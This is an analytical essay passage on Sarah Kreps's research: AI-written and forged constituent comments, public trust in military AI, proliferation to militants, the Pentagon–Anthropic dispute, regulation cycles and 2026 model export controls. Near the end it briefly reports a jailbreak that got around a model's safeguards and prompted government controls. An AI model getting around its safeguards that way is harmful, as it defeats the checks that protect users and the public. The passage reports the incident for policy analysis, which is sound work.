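In the best-known recent case, Southern California's air quality agency received more than 20,000 emails opposing proposed fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters before a June 2025 vote. Its agenda items usually draw fewer than ten comments. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5. A consultant had run the email campaign through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote, according to a Los Angeles Times report that ran in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

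The evidence for both halves of that headline is thin. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive has denied using AI in this campaign. The board was also under other pressure, since almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, by the consultant's count, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge them in court. There is better reason to suspect forgery. The agency wrote to 172 of the supposed senders, and three of the five who answered knew nothing about the letters. Five answers are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 letters were false.

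Elsewhere, officials uncovered fakes by talking to the people named on them. Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents had never sent them. In Idaho, Finney (2025) reports, state senators recognized their neighbors' names on emails about taxes and school choice, and the neighbors said they had not written them. Reporters have not established that AI wrote either set. A stolen name passes the check that legislators in Kreps and Kriner's study relied on, because it belongs to a local voter, but that voter can deny having written the email.

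Faking the number of comments can be even simpler. Until September 2026, anyone attaching a file to a comment on regulations.gov, the federal government's comment site, could declare that it represented up to 999,999 people. The site then added that number to its public total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe a test that raised one count from 310 to over a million by the next day. Journalists had reported 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal grants, when the true number was about 164,000.

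### Remedies for faked mail

Kreps and Kriner suggested using software to detect machine-written text, and put the accuracy of such tools at close to 90 percent. Even at that accuracy, half of the letters flagged could be written by people. If a tenth of an office's mail were machine-written and the software classified 90 percent of each kind correctly, then out of 1,000 letters it would flag 90 of the 100 written by machines, but also 90 of the 900 written by people. Watermarking, in which a model's developer builds a statistical pattern into its choice of words, could be more reliable, but only for models whose developers use it.

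Another problem with both methods is that they don't check whether the person named on a letter exists, lives in the district and agreed to send it, which is what an office needs to know. A real constituent may ask ChatGPT to polish a sincere letter, and the Cornell students' letters would have passed any AI detector even though they weren't from constituents. The Southern California agency has considered a secure portal for comments, which comes closer to solving this problem, but every added step will put off some honest writers.

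California's legislature has instead considered a bill under which AI systems would not count as "members of the public" in the state's laws on public comments and records, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026). The bill cleared its second committee unanimously, according to the Office of Senator Christopher Cabaldon. It might help an agency turn away an automated program acting on its own, but the agency would still have to detect letters forged in residents' names.

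Officials could also depend less on mail. Kreps (2023) recommended ways of listening that are "more immune to AI" in *The Perils and Prospects of Generative AI in Democratic Representation*, a set of slides for the president's science advisers. Kriner has named district polls and town meetings as options. Polls are harder to flood but show less clearly who cares most. Town meetings show this because attending takes an evening, but they reach few people. The political scientist Michael Neblo thinks there could be more of them. In testimony to Congress, Neblo (2025) cited a survey in which more than 70 percent of Americans were willing to engage with their members of Congress.

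Kreps expects democratic institutions to adapt. She told Blackwood that the move from paper letters to email was a bigger change than the move from email templates to GPT-3. Federal agencies already have some protection, because the law on rulemaking does not require them to consider how many comments they receive. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out that agencies focus instead on the substance of each distinct argument. A thousand AI-written versions of one argument should therefore count no more than a single letter. Legislators cannot disregard numbers so easily, because they need the votes of the people who write to them.

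## What does Kreps argue about military AI and AI regulation?

In her work on military AI, Kreps mostly studies whether people who know AI is being used will accept it, and who should control it. This differs from her studies of news stories and letters, which tested whether AI could fool people who did not know they were dealing with it. She thinks nobody could enforce an outright ban on AI, but that governments still have some power over it.

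### Do people support AI they do not trust?

In *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"*, Kreps, George and colleagues (2023) proposed that people show a "puzzling willingness to support or use" AI technologies they do not trust. They call this the trust paradox and compare it to the way many people use social media heavily while worrying about their privacy. Kreps's co-authors were Julie George, Adi Rao and Paul Lushenko, who is now at the US Army War College.

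They surveyed 1,008 American adults in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Each person read several descriptions of imaginary AI systems (four, according to the article, though its 5,040 ratings imply five). After each one, respondents rated from 1 to 5 whether they supported its use and whether they trusted it. The descriptions combined four features at random:

- the task, which was driving cars, armed drones, surgery, social media moderation or police surveillance
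- who was in control, which was a human, the machine, or each in turn
- how often the system was correct, which was 85, 90 or 99 percent of the time
- who regulated it, which was government agencies, private industry or the users themselves

Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately.

Accuracy mattered most, and raising it from 85 to 99 percent increased support by 0.39 points on the five-point scale. Full autonomy lowered support by 0.13 points compared with human control, while letting control switch between human and machine made no clear difference. Police surveillance was more popular than driverless cars, but support for armed drones did not differ measurably from support for driverless cars. Respondents did not seem to care who did the regulating.

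Support was higher than trust for all five technologies. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was 0.054 for armed drones and ranged from 0.045 for social media moderation to 0.059 for police surveillance. That is about 0.2 points on the original scale, as if one respondent in five had rated trust one step lower than support.

This is thin evidence for a paradox. The article's regression figures imply an average of about 3.5 for support and 3.3 for trust, both above the neutral midpoint of 3, so the average respondent mildly trusted these systems and supported them slightly more. Averages also don't show how many people support a system they distrust. The gap was just as large (0.052) for systems described as having no autonomy. People may agree more readily that they "support" something than that they "trust" it, and the study included no ordinary technology for comparison. *Beyond the machine*,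 a later paper on public trust, describes the paradox as a willingness to use AI despite "limited or ambivalent trust," which fits the numbers better than the original definition.

Kreps and her co-authors ran a second experiment to explain these attitudes. Respondents read about drones, cars or social media moderation, with AI either assisting human judgment or replacing it. Of the five possible reasons the researchers analyzed, four mattered: fear of missing out, optimism about future safeguards, and beliefs that the benefits outweigh the risks and that AI does the job efficiently. The fifth, transparency, did not matter. But this analysis concentrated on social media moderation without human judgment, the least popular use, so it helps explain why people disliked automated moderation but does little to explain why people would support drones they distrust.

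Another odd result was that respondents viewed drones more favorably when AI replaced human judgment than when it assisted. The article suggests that people may not know that a human still authorizes strikes, or may be more open to autonomous drones than scholars assume. The first experiment suggested the opposite, but it averaged the effect of autonomy over all five technologies.

### What can a government learn from stated support?

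Researchers can compare people's support for social media with their use of it, but almost nobody in the survey will ever operate an armed drone. Their support for armed drones is an opinion about what the military should do, and the study cannot show whether they would act on that opinion by voting or protesting.

The answers are still useful for comparing designs. They suggest that a government would gain more public support by making a system more accurate than by moving oversight from one body to another. But respondents were given accuracy as a percentage, without an explanation of what an error would involve. A false positive may kill a civilian in a drone strike, whereas in social media moderation it deletes a post. In Kreps's earlier drone experiment, support fell by almost half when the question mentioned civilian deaths, so people who approve of a drone described as "85 percent"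 accurate may stop supporting it after its first mistake.

Opinion also depends on what other countries are doing. In a Gallup poll reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 48 percent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 percent supported it, but views shifted when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was building them. This is more direct evidence than anything in the trust study that fear of falling behind affects attitudes to weapons. A government could therefore find support for or against the same weapon depending on which question it asked.

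Even the effect of autonomy is uncertain. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three survey experiments on military systems and found that the degree of autonomy had little effect on the public's trust in the systems' reliability. Their result differs little from Kreps's, since the effect she found was only about a tenth of a point.

### Trust among military officers

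Lushenko has put the question to the people who would use these weapons, in studies that Kreps did not co-write. In October 2023 he surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, varying nine features of an imaginary AI system. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, called it a serious problem that officers can approve systems they don't trust. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, found that officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight conditions. The survey drew nearly 100 responses from a convenience sample, according to Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify*, which is small for testing nine features and may not represent the officer corps.

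An officer who approves a system without trusting it is not necessarily making a mistake, because doubt may lead the officer to check its advice. A West Point paper described by Defense One (2026) considers two opposite errors, relying too much on automation and distrusting it too soon. In an experiment reported in UC Merced's *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (2024), a robot gave participants random advice on simulated life-or-death decisions. About two-thirds let it change their minds, even though the researchers had told them the advice could be wrong.

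A single rating is therefore weak evidence of whether someone will use AI well. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, argue that trust in AI "is not one thing" and differs between systems, people and situations. The assumption that the human stays in charge is also open to an ethical objection. Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke, in *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, discuss the prospect of "minotaurs," teams in which AI directs the humans. In such a team, a soldier's willingness to cooperate with the machine could be part of the ethical problem.

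### AI in the hands of militants and criminals

In *Democratizing Harm*, Kreps (2021) described past proliferation problems such as nuclear weapons as "comparatively easy" next to AI. Only states have built nuclear weapons, because a bomb takes great wealth, scarce materials and specialized scientists, and the states that had them had strong reasons to stop others from getting them. AI is cheaper, some of it is open source, and companies and universities develop most of it for civilian purposes. Kreps expected terrorists, hackers and drug traffickers to use AI to carry out drone attacks, find victims and security holes online, and spread disinformation.

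Her evidence on weapons is mostly about drones. She cites a count of 440 attacks by non-state groups using armed drones, 433 of them in the Middle East and North Africa and nearly all after August 2016. The count is evidence of how fast militants take up a cheap weapon, but not that they used AI. Kreps wrote that nobody had yet deployed a drone that attacked targets with full autonomy. Her most detailed case of AI in a killing is the shooting of the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, which she attributes to a state, Israel. Software recognized his face and corrected for the delay in the remote link, and a person fired the gun. Two years later Lushenko wrote that combatants had used fully autonomous weapons in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Gaza and Ukraine, though how autonomous those weapons were is disputed.

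Kreps also explained why accuracy would not make such weapons acceptable. Even if software could always tell a fighter from a civilian, the laws of war would still require that civilian deaths not be excessive compared with the military gain, and no fixed number defines "excessive." A programmer could tell the drone to call off a strike when a child is within 25 meters, but that rule might not suit a case where the child has a weapon or the target is about to attack a school. This argument makes the public's enthusiasm for accuracy in the trust study less reassuring, because a drone could identify people correctly 99 percent of the time and still have no good way to handle such cases.

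Kreps opposed outright bans because the software is too widespread, and doubted that an international regulator would help because militants would be outside its reach. Instead, she wanted manufacturers to program limits into commercial drones, such as no-fly zones. She also favored training more technical experts and having democracies agree on norms. The flight limits have the same weakness as a ban, since a group able to adapt open-source software can probably do without the manufacturer's, but they would still stop less skilled attackers. Her case against bans is weaker for states, because a treaty that militants ignore might still restrain the armies that build the most capable weapons, and so reduce what militants can steal or buy.

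### When the military is the customer

Kreps's proposal assumes that a company and its government want to stop the same people. But in 2026 Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use." On March 4 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to keep the department and its contractors from using the company's products, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A California judge largely blocked the designation later that month, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Is a Test of Control* (2026).

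The Pentagon's chief technology officer said that 90 percent of its classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic by September (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that it was still unclear in October whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. It traces the Pentagon's dependence to decades of privatization in military technology, which fits Kreps's 2021 observation that the private sector was leading AI development.

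Rosen (2026), in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, treats the episode as a failure of governance. The dispute does expose a gap in partnerships as a remedy, because a company's limits on its product bind a powerful customer only as long as that customer cannot go elsewhere. If the public wants firm limits on military AI, Congress would have to write them. The trust study offers little guidance on that choice, because its respondents rated "private industry" and "public government agencies" as regulators in the abstract, without considering a conflict between them.

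### The five-stage cycle

Kreps (2027) gives a general account of regulation in *Harnessing Disruption*, which describes five stages that disruptive technologies go through. A technology emerges, early warnings follow, and then a crisis hits. The crisis leads to agenda-setting, when politicians accept that they must deal with the problem, and finally institutions respond. Kreps counts nuclear arms control as a success and social media as a case where responses came too late or failed altogether. This summary is based on the publisher's description and an abstract, which outline the argument. According to booksellers, Oxford University Press is due to publish the hardback on January 5, 2027, and one listed the audiobook for June 2, 2026.

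The history of nuclear weapons can be fitted to these stages. Physicists discovered fission in 1938, and some of the scientists who built the bomb warned of an arms race before the United States used it in 1945. An American plan for international control failed in 1946. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, and limits on missiles in 1972. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although luck and deterrence may deserve as much credit as treaties. The success is not permanent, since the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range arsenals expired in February 2026.

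Warnings about privacy and false stories on social media came early, and the crisis came with Russia's campaign in the 2016 US election. Congress held hearings but passed no comprehensive law, while the European Union passed one in 2022. The cycle alone does not explain why they responded differently to the same technology and much the same crisis. Politics and where the companies are based probably explain more.

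The cycle predicts an order of events, but apparently not their timing or outcome. Even the order is hard to test if historians can choose afterwards which event counts as the crisis. If the nuclear crisis was Hiroshima, an effective response took almost two decades, but if it was the Cuban missile crisis, the response took months. At least one effective rule counts against the cycle because it came before any crisis. In 1995 governments agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. Cases like this are easy to miss in a book about technologies that did cause disruption.

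Kreps's advice is also in tension with the cycle. She wants policymakers to recognize the stage they are in and act before the damage is irreversible, but recognizing the warning stage will not help much if a crisis is a necessary stage. The most sensible reading is that crises usually come first because politicians are slow, and that knowing this might make them a little faster. On that reading the advice is useful, but the cycle is a tendency with exceptions.

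### Can governments control software like nuclear weapons?

Kreps's own argument from 2021 is the best objection to the nuclear comparison. Inspectors can look for enriched uranium, but anyone who has a trained model can copy the file, and no treaty can recall a model once its developer has published it.

The comparison works better for building the most advanced models, which takes large data centers and advanced chips that few companies can produce. Governments can track those, at least roughly. But controls on new models would not affect models already published, and today's most advanced model may run on much cheaper hardware in a few years. The nuclear powers also had a reason to cooperate that may be missing here. Dodge and Hochberg point out in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) that the United States and China are investing heavily in AI because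 it could greatly increase a state's power.

The comparison can also be used against the companies that make it. The Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) notes that Anthropic had helped make the case for treating powerful AI as a proliferation risk. The government then used the same reasoning to argue that it could not leave such a technology to a private company. These objections don't refute Kreps's broader point that institutions can adapt to a dangerous technology, but they do show that most of the specific methods of nuclear arms control are a poor fit for AI.

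### Chips and China

Kreps has argued against bringing the whole chip industry to the United States. In an article on the website of UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, she and her co-authors responded to the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidizes American factories. They cited an estimate that making each region self-sufficient would cost $1 trillion upfront and raise chip prices by 35 to 65 percent. No country controls every step of production, and the most important equipment suppliers are Dutch and Japanese. They recommended closer cooperation with allies and more visas for skilled workers, and expected this to raise the US share of world production only from 10 to 12 percent.

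The article's cost argument is strong, but its security argument is weaker. The article begins with the danger of having key factories in places such as Taiwan, and cooperation with Taiwan does not remove that danger. More partners elsewhere would help, but they would also need new factories, with many of the same costs.

The article is about how Americans get chips, but by 2026 much of the dispute was about whether China should get them. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, criticized the Trump administration for relaxing export controls and warned that it might be giving up a long-term technological advantage for short-term stability. WiredGov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), however, argues that restricting chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. Kreps's case for working with allies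 is compatible with either position. In 2021, she was concerned instead that China's AI cooperation with Russia could produce technology that later reached non-state groups through exports or black markets.

### Testing the cycle on the events of June 2026

The US government's attempt to review new models before release is a test of the five stages, though this reading is not Kreps's own. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to its Mythos models, which were good at finding security flaws in software. That looks like emergence together with an early warning. The problem was on the agenda by May, when the White House had prepared an order that would encourage companies to submit advanced models for voluntary federal review. On May 21 President Trump delayed signing it, worried that it might "get in the way" of the US lead over China, according to FGS Global's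 *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026).

The closest thing to a crisis came afterwards, on June 12, when Anthropic shut off access to its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because the administration had placed export controls on them. The trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, and Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had alerted the government, Masnick (2026) reported on Techdirt. Kelley (2026) reported in *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model* that more than 30 people from industry and universities signed a letter asking the administration to free the model, partly because defenders needed it to patch their networks. The models returned on July 1.

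Here agenda-setting came before the jailbreak, which seems closer to another warning than a crisis. The episode therefore counts against a strict order of stages, but it supports Kreps's more hopeful claim that governments can act before a disaster. It is less clear that they acted well, since the controls lasted less than three weeks and also cut off people who were using the models for defense.

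It is also too early to call the result an institutional response. A June order set up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), called this framework and the export controls together a licensing system in practice. But according to The Information, the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot judge whether the reviews make any model safer.
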